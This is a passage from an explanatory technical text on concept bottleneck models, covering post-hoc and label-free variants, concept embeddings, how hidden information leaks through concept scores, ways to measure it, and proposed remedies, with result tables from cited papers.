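Developers can respond by adding concepts or accepting the loss. Some instead build what *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) calls a concept sidechannel model, which gives f information beyond the concepts. Koh and colleagues had considered connecting the input directly to the answer and pointed out the drawback. If the connection also carries information about bone spurs, correcting the bone-spur value no longer removes the spur from the model's calculation.

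### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

Labelling 112 attributes for thousands of photographs is expensive, and few datasets have such labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid most of this labelling by starting with an already trained network. They leave the network unchanged and use the list of numbers z that it computes for each image.

To find the concept "stripes", the method uses 50 pairs of images, one with stripes and one without, which can come from a different dataset. A linear classifier finds the direction in the space of z that best separates the two groups. An image's value for "stripes" is how far its z extends in that direction. A linear model then predicts the answer from the image's values for all the concepts.

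They can also use CLIP instead of example images. CLIP is a pair of networks that represent pictures and written descriptions in the same space, so its representation of the word "stripes" can serve as the direction.

When the concepts are not enough to predict the answer well, a hybrid version adds a second predictor r that works directly from z, making the prediction f(concepts) + r(z). The developers train f first and then fit r to f's errors.

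| Task | Original network | Post-hoc bottleneck | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |

The plain bottleneck scored 11 points lower than the original network on CIFAR-10, which is too large a loss to support Yuksekgonul and colleagues' description of the two as comparable everywhere except on CIFAR-100. Using concepts from CLIP raised the scores to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.0% on CIFAR-100. CLIP is less reliable for specialised terms such as the "blue-whitish veils" that dermatologists look for.

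The hybrid recovers most of the lost accuracy by giving up the restriction to features that humans can understand, because r can use any feature in z. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes such a connection as reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by editing models. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. They deleted the weight that linked "dog" to "table" and rescaled the remaining weights. Such an edit changes how the model treats every image, whereas an intervention changes only one prediction. Over ten such scenarios, editing raised the plain bottleneck's accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0%, but the hybrid's only from 65.7% to 71.3%, presumably because r still received information about the dog.

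In a second experiment, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete without knowing what had changed between training and testing. They took about 34 seconds per scenario, and every volunteer improved average accuracy. This time the hybrid gained almost as much as the plain bottleneck (9.4 points against 9.9), so r does not always undo an edit.

### Letting other models choose and score the concepts

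Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed people from the choice of concepts as well. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Then discard phrases that are too long, too close to a class name, nearly identical to another phrase, or absent from the training images.
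2. Run every training image through an existing network to get z, and through CLIP to get a score for how well the image matches each phrase.
3. Learn a matrix W_c so that each entry of W_c·z rises and falls with CLIP's score for one phrase. Drop the phrases for which this fails.
4. Learn a final layer W_F that predicts the class from these entries, with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class so that people can read them.

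The table compares the result with the original network and with a version of that network that has an equally sparse final layer but no concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Original | Original, sparse | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| Birds | 211 | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
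| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

The loss is between 2.4 and 5.0 points, and some of it comes from the sparse final layer. But the restriction is weaker. Asking what people commonly see around an object can put shortcuts on the list, such as grass for cows. People can at least understand those shortcuts. A more serious problem is that nobody has checked whether the value labeled "grass" measures grass.

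Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues checked this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), using artificial images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. When CLIP supplied the concept labels, the full model classified 99% of the objects correctly. They then replaced its learned f with the correct rule for deriving the class from shape, colour and texture. This rule gives the right class whenever the concept values are accurate, but accuracy fell to 54%. With labels from Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a written description, accuracy fell from 100% to 4%, compared with 2.8% for guessing.

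The learned f had compensated for concept values that did not match their names. When the researchers flipped a random quarter of the true labels, the correct rule still scored 98%, so the number of wrong labels was not the decisive factor. Unlike consistent mistakes, random ones tend to cancel out in training. The test was difficult for Grounding DINO, which had learned from natural photographs rather than geometric shapes on white backgrounds, so these models may label ordinary photographs better.

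In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the design. The label-free model computes W_F·(W_c·z), and multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by one. If the list of concepts is long enough, the model can therefore do whatever a linear classifier on z could do, regardless of the names on the list. When they replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", a linear bottleneck still classified more than 85% of images from 100 ImageNet classes correctly. After they added a simple non-linear step to the part that computes the concepts, random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

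Later methods also do not need CLIP. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) applied their method to more than 40 image classifiers and reported higher accuracy than bottlenecks trained using CLIP. Higher accuracy does not show whether the concept values match their names.

### Replacing each concept value with a vector

Concept embedding models keep the hand-made labels but widen the bottleneck. For each concept, the model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for the case where the concept is present and v⁻ for the case where it is absent. It also predicts a probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

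p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻.

To intervene, a person sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. During training, the algorithm randomly makes these corrections about a quarter of the time so that f learns to respond to them.

With 112 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, f receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. The vectors help most when the concepts are incomplete. In one artificial task, concept embeddings and similar designs were up to 45 points more accurate than bottlenecks that pass on a single value per concept. On a set of celebrity photographs with only six labelled concepts and 256 classes, the concept embedding model was about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

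But v⁺ and v⁻ both depend on the image. Two photographs of birds with white wings can have the same p and very different vectors, and f can use the difference. Even after someone corrects every concept, f receives information that none of the named concepts describes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that accuracy held up well when they deliberately set a few concepts to the wrong value, and they suggested that the wrong vector still carried useful information about the answer. This protects users from their own mistakes, but it also means the concepts do not fully control the answer.

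Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much a model's accuracy depends on information outside the named concept values. Their concept embedding model identified 76.9% of birds, while a linear classifier that received only its concept probabilities identified 69.7%. When the models learned from labels of individual photographs, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. The vectors thus account for about 7 to 15 percentage points of accuracy that a person could not trace from the concept probabilities.

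### The gap in current models

Tapli and colleagues compared bottlenecks with unrestricted linear classifiers, which use the same image network without concepts. To narrow the gap in accuracy, they trained f to imitate the unrestricted classifier's outputs as well as predict the right answer. With ResNet-50, an older image network, this raised accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the unrestricted classifier. On Places365, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.4%, compared with 47.3% for the unrestricted classifier.

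The gap on ImageNet depends heavily on which networks are used. The table shows results for four image networks, each paired with four vision-language models that score the concepts.

| Image network | Unrestricted | Bottleneck, worst pairing | Bottleneck, best pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 85.56% | 90.12% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 89.28% | 92.22% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 88.40% | 93.68% |
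| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 93.56% | 96.14% |

With the best pairing, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points, so a developer with a strong image network loses very little on this task.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) came close to the accuracy of unrestricted classifiers while using far fewer concepts than comparable methods. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks z down into thousands of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. An algorithm repeatedly finds the images on which the bottleneck and an unrestricted classifier disagree most, and adds the pattern that best explains the disagreement to the bottleneck. After the patterns have been selected, another AI system proposes names for them, ideally for a person to check.

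This reverses the order that Koh and colleagues used. Nobody decides in advance which features are acceptable, so the selection can include a pattern that predicts well but has no good name. But a person can examine a few dozen patterns and reject the suspicious ones, which would be impractical with 4,505.

High accuracy is weak evidence that a model depends on its named concepts. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks of the same size built from random directions in z, which have no meaning. Tapli and colleagues caution that their most accurate models still need testing for whether the concept values carry information beyond the concepts themselves.

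## How does hidden information get through a concept bottleneck?

A bottleneck gives f a short list of concept values, which in most models are numbers instead of a plain yes or no. If g outputs 0.93 for "curved beak" on one photograph and 0.71 on another, both round to "yes", but f can still use the difference. This leakage mainly affects soft concepts, which g passes on as probabilities or scores. Hard concepts, which g rounds to yes or no, can leak less information.

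### What a score contains besides the concept

A network detects a concept by learning a boundary between inputs that have it and inputs that don't. A soft value depends on which side of the boundary an input is on and how far it is from the boundary.

Suppose each input is a point (u, v), and the two concepts are "u is positive" and "v is positive". The score s = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is above ½ exactly when u is positive, so it always predicts the first concept correctly. But f can also use it to compute the exact value of u, which is ln(s/(1 − s)). If the second concept has the same kind of score, f can recover the whole input. If the scores were rounded to 0 or 1, f could recover only the signs of u and v.

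*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) demonstrated this mechanism with concepts that should have been useless. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The training and test images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". Half of the digits were odd, so a classifier given the true values could only guess and would be right 50% of the time.

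The researchers trained the model sequentially, so g learned only the two concepts and nothing about odd and even. They then trained f on g's two probabilities, and f classified 69% of the test digits correctly.

A perfect g would have output 0 for every image. But g computed its probabilities with the same kind of formula as s above, which approaches 0 without reaching it, and its outputs were closer to 0 for some images than for others. These differences correlated with each image's position along the direction in which the images vary most (−0.72 and −0.67). That position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

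In another artificial task, the predicted concepts were more useful than the true ones. A classifier given the true concepts was 74.5% accurate. Although g predicted the concepts with only 87.0% accuracy, f reached 95.9% using g's raw scores. When g output probabilities instead, f's accuracy fell to 89.5%, so the amount of leakage depends on g's design as well as on the concepts.

### Recovering a concept that is not on the list

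Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a bottleneck that lacked a concept the task required. They drew three independent numbers for each example and labelled it positive if at least two of them were above zero. The three concepts were whether each number was above zero, and they gave a jointly trained bottleneck only the first two.

They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The true values of the first two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because they disagree in half of all cases and the third concept then decides the label. The bottleneck reached 0.999, even though it had no score for the third concept. Its two scores predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so they would have looked accurate if checked, but each also predicted the third concept with an AUC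 of about 0.75.

The same thing happens with real x-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee data with one of the ten concepts at a time. The joint models had a typical error (RMSE) between 0.44 and 0.50, while predictors given the true value of the same concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so the other nine made little difference.

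Sequential models with one concept had errors between 0.56 and 0.76, much closer to the errors from using the true values. Their errors were still slightly lower for nine of the ten concepts, which fits the finding that sequential training also leaks information. Some of this leakage may be harmless, since a value of 1.6 for bone spurs could describe a spur between two grades, which a radiologist would understand.

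### The coin game with a leaking score

In the coin game, a bottleneck with the concepts A (coin touched) and B (wall reached) was supposed to leave 4 objectives instead of 64. C, the faint pattern, was not on the list. Now suppose that g's value for A also depends slightly on C:

- 0.99 if the agent has touched the coin and the pattern is present
- 0.95 if it has touched the coin and the pattern is absent
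- 0.05 if it hasn't touched the coin and the pattern is present
- 0.01 if it hasn't touched the coin and the pattern is absent

All four values round to the right answer for A. But each combination of A and C has its own value, so f can compute any function of A, B and C. All 64 objectives therefore fit the training data again. Even if A were the only concept on the list, the leak would raise the number of objectives that fit from 1 to 4.

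The designers would get no warning of the leak, because the predictions for A would be perfectly accurate even in levels where the coin and the pattern didn't appear together. Training wouldn't discourage the leak either. The coin and the pattern always appear together in training, so g can base its value for A on either one or on a mixture.

### Why meaningless concepts can work

Random strings could serve as concepts in a linear bottleneck because each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, which the image network computes. If z has d numbers, f can recover all of them from d linearly independent scores.

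A bottleneck with fewer than d scores can still approximate a linear function of z. *VLG-CBM* (2024) shows that when the bottleneck's weights are random, the expected error falls linearly as the number of concepts grows, reaching zero at d concepts.

A classifier only has to keep the classes apart, so it doesn't need to reproduce z exactly. Wang and Paschke (2026) state in *Concept Flow Models* that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using z, then a number of random concepts proportional to d will preserve that separation with high probability. They tested this using CLIP, whose z has 512 numbers, and phrases drawn at random from an English dictionary. With only 64 phrases, a bottleneck classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.6% for a linear classifier that used z directly. These phrases, an eighth of d in number, were nearly enough, probably because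 ten easily distinguished classes differ in only a few directions.

On CIFAR-10, 60 random phrases gave 89.2% accuracy, only slightly below the figure of about 91% for 60 relevant ones. Relevance mattered more for birds, where 400 random phrases gave 52.2% and 400 relevant ones 65.1%. Still, a model that identifies half of the photographs from 200 species using unrelated phrases is clearly not relying on what the phrases mean. This can also happen when the phrases are relevant to the task. In one of Wang and Paschke's examples, a photograph of a cat activated the concepts "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" in an ordinary bottleneck.

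Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same pattern on birds, CIFAR-10 and their artificial objects. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck.

Rounding the values reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Mahinpei and colleagues defined random concepts by dividing the space of possible images with random planes, then used them to predict whether a digit (0, 1, 6 or 7) was even. Accuracy with one random concept was 59.2% using soft values and 55.8% using hard ones, and with 100 concepts it rose to 92.4% and 78.3%. A hundred yes/no answers can narrow down an image considerably even if no single answer means anything to a person. Hard values that match the true concepts do not leak in the strict sense, so the weakness here is in the list of concepts.

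### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

If g predicts the colour of a wing from the whole bird, the value for "wing colour" can contain information about the whole bird. Margeloiu and colleagues checked for this with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Independent training gave the same result, so joint training was not the cause. The researchers caution that saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

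*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) used a more direct test, which was to black out parts of each photograph. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted value of a concept changed by an average of 0.113 when the body part it describes was covered, and by 0.107 when an unrelated part was covered. In one example, the model's prediction for "tail colour" did not change when the tail was covered. The difference was larger for photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons (0.144 against 0.095).

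Another experiment used artificial images in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently of the others. The networks identified every shape correctly. But when an attack changed only the pixels outside a concept's position, the concept's value moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. This is a harsh test, because the attack could change those pixels by any amount. Adversarial training did not solve the problem, since the value still moved by 0.6 to 0.9.

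Raman and colleagues distinguish this problem from leakage. If g computes a value for "tail colour" from the head, that value may still encode only the tail's colour. But it depends on features other than the one it is named after, and some of these may be invisible to people.

The bird labels may be part of the problem, because they describe the species even when part of the bird is hidden. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, used images that were each labelled accurately. Each image showed three playing cards, and each of the 52 cards was a concept. When they traced which pixels supported a concept, the correct card usually accounted for 70–80% of the support that fell on the three cards. In a network trained without concept labels, it accounted for only 30–40%, close to an even split.

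This worked only when the cards appeared in varied combinations. Another version had equally accurate labels but only six different hands, and the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts always appeared together. Most concepts in that version did not match their cards, because g could not learn which of the three cards each label referred to. The coin and the wall in the coin game are ambiguous for the same reason.

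The results were mixed for real chest x-rays, whose training labels were extracted automatically from radiologists' reports. The areas radiologists outlined accounted for at most about 40% of any concept's support. This figure is not comparable with those for the cards, because it is based on support from the entire image. The network used different areas for different concepts when all of the x-rays were included, but much the same area for every concept when the researchers kept only x-rays with the same combination of findings.

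### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduced two measures that compare predicted concept values with true ones. Let c_i be the true value of concept i, ĉ_i the predicted value and y the answer. I(a; b) is how many bits knowing a provides about b, and H is uncertainty in bits, as before.

Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a predicted value provides about the answer:

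CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two predicted values provide about each other:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)·H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)·H(c_j))).

A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. Suppose that in the odd-or-even task, a classifier could recognise 69% of the odd digits and 69% of the even ones from a single concept's score. The score would provide at least 0.11 of the one bit needed to tell odd from even. The true concept provides none, so that concept's CTL would be at least 0.11.

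A concept bottleneck can leak information even when all its predictions are correct. Parisini and colleagues compared two bottlenecks on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly, so replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones only changed scores such as 0.97 to exactly 1. After this change, one model was still fully accurate, but the accuracy of the other, which was trained with a weaker penalty for concept errors, fell by 67 percentage points.

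Across six datasets, the correlation between CTL and this kind of loss ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. Leakage tended to be higher when the penalty for concept errors was weak, when about a third of the concepts were missing, and when f was too simple to express the true relation between the concepts and the answer.

CTL looks at one concept at a time. If the value for "wing colour" also reveals the shape of the beak, CTL counts this as leakage about the species, even if beak shape is also one of the listed concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead propose I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the predicted values together provide about the answer once the true values are known. They estimate it by comparing a classifier that receives only the true values with one that receives both the true and predicted values. On artificial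 data where they controlled the leakage, the estimates mostly followed it, but a few were negative, although the information itself can't be.

Researchers still define these measures in slightly different ways. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same CTL but scales ICL differently, so ICL figures from different papers may not be comparable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which argues for tolerating leakage, also says that a concept leaks about the task when its predicted value provides more information about the answer than its true value does.

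### Models that ignore their concepts

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to four kinds of model. The models had to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, using 12 concepts that described the robots' bodies. The list of concepts was incomplete because 40% of the test robots had a foot shape that none of them covered.

Besides a plain bottleneck and a concept embedding model, the researchers tested ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors, and ECBM, which learns to predict the concepts and the answer together. In a separate test, they rounded a model's concept predictions to yes or no. The last column of the table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots chosen for that test.

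| Model | CTL | ICL | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

ECBM has almost no leakage by either measure, but its answers don't necessarily come from the concepts. Unless somebody intervenes, it predicts the answer from the image, so information can reach the answer without passing through the concept values. CTL and ICL only measure leakage in those values. A model could score exactly zero on both by predicting every concept correctly, even if it used none of them to predict the answer.

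The rounding test exposes the problem because ECBM switches to using its concepts when someone sets their values. ECBM became less accurate even though the test used its own values, rounded. The plain bottleneck's scores contained some extra information about the answer, but rounding them did not reduce accuracy, so f evidently did not depend on that information. The CTL and ICL figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

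Leakage is also hard to measure in concept embedding models. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger training on the concepts reduced leakage in these models' concept probabilities, but the vectors that f uses came to contain more information about other concepts. Measuring only the probabilities would therefore underestimate the leakage.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tried correcting concepts on photographs of 25 bird species. When they corrected all the concepts in a bottleneck trained on human labels for each photograph, its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. A label-free bottleneck's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% after the corrections. These figures come from one run, and the drop could be partly because the label-free bottleneck's concept values never matched their names.

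The results on the robots help separate the two explanations. When CLIP supplied the concept labels, replacing the label-free model's concept scores with the true values lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points. Just rounding the scores to yes or no lowered it by 11.3 points. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the extra information in the scores, rather than from correcting them.

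## Can leakage be stopped, and should it be?

The simplest remedy for leakage is to use hard concepts. In the coin game, rounding g's values for "coin touched" hides C from f and leaves only the 4 objectives that depend on the coin and the wall. But rounding can lower accuracy, and it works less well when the list of concepts is long.

### Why many hard concepts still leak

A list of k yes/no values can distinguish up to 2^k kinds of input. Ten values allow 1,024 combinations, and the 112 bird attributes allow about 5 × 10³³. Each value indicates which side of one boundary an image is on. With enough boundaries, each combination of values corresponds to a small region in the space of images, and f can learn which class is most common there.

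Mahinpei and colleagues saw this with their random planes. Hard values from ten planes let f tell even digits from odd ones 73.3% of the time, and 50 planes raised this to 78.2%. Another 50 planes added only 0.1 points with hard values, but 2.7 points with soft values. Rounding therefore limited the leak in this test. But the planes' coefficients were all positive, so most of the hard values probably showed only whether the image contained more than a certain amount of ink. More varied planes might have leaked more information.

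Hard values can also leak information through g's mistakes. If g wrongly predicts "webbed feet" for most birds photographed over water, an f trained on g's predictions can learn to treat that value as a sign of water. Training f on true concept values prevents this, because its training data then contains none of g's mistakes.

### Predicting the concepts in order

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained f on true values and tried to recover the accuracy that hard concepts lose. One cause of the loss is that g normally predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a lizard, so g gives "fur" and "scales" 50% each. Their hard model draws many sets of yes/no values from g's probabilities, runs f on each set and averages the answers. If it draws the two values separately, a quarter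 of the sets will have both fur and scales, and a quarter will have neither.

Their autoregressive model instead predicts each concept from the image and the values it has already drawn. After it draws "fur", the probability of "scales" drops to almost zero, so nearly every set describes either a cat or a lizard. The table shows results on the bird photographs; λ is the weight on concept errors in joint training.

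| Bottleneck | All 112 attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the soft model almost never got every attribute right but still identified most of the birds, so its answers cannot have come from accurate descriptions. The autoregressive model was only one percentage point less accurate than the best soft model. On hospital records, where the task was to predict a warning score from patients' vital signs, the autoregressive model was slightly more accurate than any soft model (48.5% against 48.0%).

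The bird comparison somewhat favours the hard models, which had a more flexible f and trained for longer. The species-wide labels also helped, because a model that recognises the species can fill in all 112 labels. The autoregressive model got all the labels right about as often as it got the species right, which suggests it was largely doing this. In that case f receives no hidden information, but g may still be inferring leg colour from the bird's head.

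The method also takes longer to train. One pass through the bird data took 83 seconds instead of 51, and one pass through the hospital data took 173 seconds instead of 27.

### A side channel that developers can switch off

If the list of concepts is incomplete, a hard bottleneck loses accuracy however well g works. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel of up to 100 extra yes/no values, which have no labels and which the model learns to use for whatever the named concepts leave out. To measure how much that is, they defined a completeness score,

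C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

which is the information that the concepts provide about the answer, divided by the information that the concepts and the input provide together. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits. If the concepts supply 6.6 of them and the photograph supplies the last one, C is about 0.87.

They also trained a small network to predict the extra values from the named concepts. When f receives these predictions instead of values computed from the image, the image can affect the answer only through the named concepts. Models trained on part of the concept list were about as accurate as soft joint bottlenecks when the side channel was on, but did no better than hard bottlenecks built without one when it was off.

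Adding unlabelled values doesn't by itself stop the named ones from leaking. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a soft joint bottleneck a spare unit for a concept missing from its list. The scores for the two named concepts still predicted the missing one with an AUC of nearly 0.7, and the spare unit did not reliably learn it. Making the scores uncorrelated did not solve the problem either, since two uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

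### Penalising extra content in each score

Ordinary training requires each score to predict its concept but does not stop the score from carrying other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that score Z_j carries about the input beyond what the true value of concept j provides.

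For a yes/no concept, the penalty is the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If two birds with curved beaks get scores of 2.4 and 3.3, training pushes both towards 3. The method also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small remaining differences harder to use. A number γ sets the strength of the penalty.

To test the method, they left some known factors, such as wall colour, off the list of concepts. They then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about these factors for someone who already knew the true concepts. The table compares a plain bottleneck with one trained under the strongest penalty.

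| Dataset | Extra content, plain | Extra content, penalised | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The models still predicted the concepts almost as accurately as before. On the simple scenes, the penalty removed the extra content but also most of the task accuracy, because the listed concepts contain little information about an object's shape. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed almost none of the extra content.

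The measure can also miss leaks. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, extra content fell to 2.5%, but the model still identified every shape. The concepts alone seem to be enough to identify only about 30%, so its scores must have contained information about the shape, while the test covered only the colours of the floor and walls.

The penalty would not help in the coin game, where g gives all winning training levels one value and all losing ones another. This leaves no variation within either group for the penalty to remove, and the leak appears only in a level where the coin and the pattern are not paired as they were in training.

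### Limiting which concepts each answer can use

Developers can also restrict the connections between concepts and answers. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have people draw a graph of which concepts may affect which classes, and the model has only those connections. They tested this on pictures of clothing with eight broad concepts, such as "clothes", "shoes" and "tops". In their graph, "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" depend directly only on "tops", so f can't use a slight difference in the score for "shoes" to tell a shirt from a pullover.

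A classifier given the true concepts was 60% accurate, while a plain bottleneck reached 91.2%, so the bottleneck must have leaked a great deal. Deleting the connections lowered accuracy to about 57%. Kalampalikis and colleagues count this as zero leakage, because they define leakage as accuracy above what the true concepts allow. A model that leaks a little and uses its concepts badly would also score zero.

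They then added a side channel, which raised accuracy to 92.4%, close to an unrestricted network's 92.7%. During training, they switched the channel off at random so that f would rely on the concepts where it could. The channel's values varied widely for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which f can identify from the concepts alone. The channel therefore seems to have filled specific gaps in the list of concepts, although nobody knows which features it used.

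Wang and Paschke's concept flow models divide the decision into steps and use a separate short list of concepts at each step. For a photograph of a cat, the model first chooses between animals and vehicles, then between smaller groups of animals, so concepts about vehicles cannot affect the choice between a cat and a dog.

Arranging a bottleneck as a tree makes meaningless concepts less useful, because each decision point needs enough random phrases of its own, while a flat bottleneck can share all of its random phrases across every class. With 60 random phrases, a tree with four decision points classified 76.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.2% for a flat bottleneck. With 60 relevant concepts, the tree reached 91.6%, about the same as flat bottlenecks, and used about 7 concepts per class instead of 57.

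The tree reduces leakage but does not stop it. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, random phrases still gave 64.9% accuracy, only six points less than relevant ones. Deeper trees isolate the concepts more strictly, but they are less accurate because each step has fewer concepts and mistakes accumulate along the path. Concept scores can also be wrong. In one example, the tree identified a belted kingfisher using "orange streaks" that the bird did not have.

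### The case for leaving some leakage in

All of these methods lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, unless they add a side channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a position paper by Espinosa Zarlenga, argues that concept lists are normally incomplete because labelling is expensive, nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need, and lists written by language models also have gaps. It argues that if people won't use inaccurate models, concept models need some leakage to be practical, and the aim should be to control it.

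The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has a named part C̄_i, which an intervention changes, and a residual part R_i, which it does not. Let R be all the residual parts together, and let the subscript −i mean "all concepts except i".

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains everything in the input that would help predict the answer and that the true concepts lack.
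- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). The named part of a concept adds as much information about the answer, beyond everything else in the model's representation, as the true concept adds beyond the other true concepts.

In the earlier example, two species differ only in a spot behind the eye. Sufficiency requires the residual to carry the one bit that says whether the spot is present. Localization fails if the residual also carries the shape of the beak. The named value for "curved beak" would then be redundant, and correcting it might not change the output of f.

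To encourage sufficiency, the paper adds a loss that it computes with all the concepts set to their true values:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

Here g(x | C := c) is g's output after every named part has received its true value, with the residual left as g computed it. The argument that this produces sufficiency has four steps:

1. With the best possible f, the average loss equals H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the true concepts and the residual.
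2. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).
3. The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C).
4. The residual comes from the input, so I(Y; R | C) cannot exceed I(Y; X | C). Reaching that limit is sufficiency.

Nothing in the loss directly requires localization. The paper's hypothesis is that networks prefer simple solutions, and that using a true value in the place where it always appears is simpler than recomputing the concept in the residual. One experiment applied the loss to 22 units of an ordinary network as if they were concept values, without penalising the network for wrong concepts. Afterwards, these units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, so the loss encourages some localization.

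### A test with 22 bird concepts

The main test used only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. The leaky model was a hybrid that passed 500 unlabelled values alongside the 22 concept values and was trained with the new loss. The strict model was an independent bottleneck.

| | Leaky hybrid | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Species right | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average AUC for the concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

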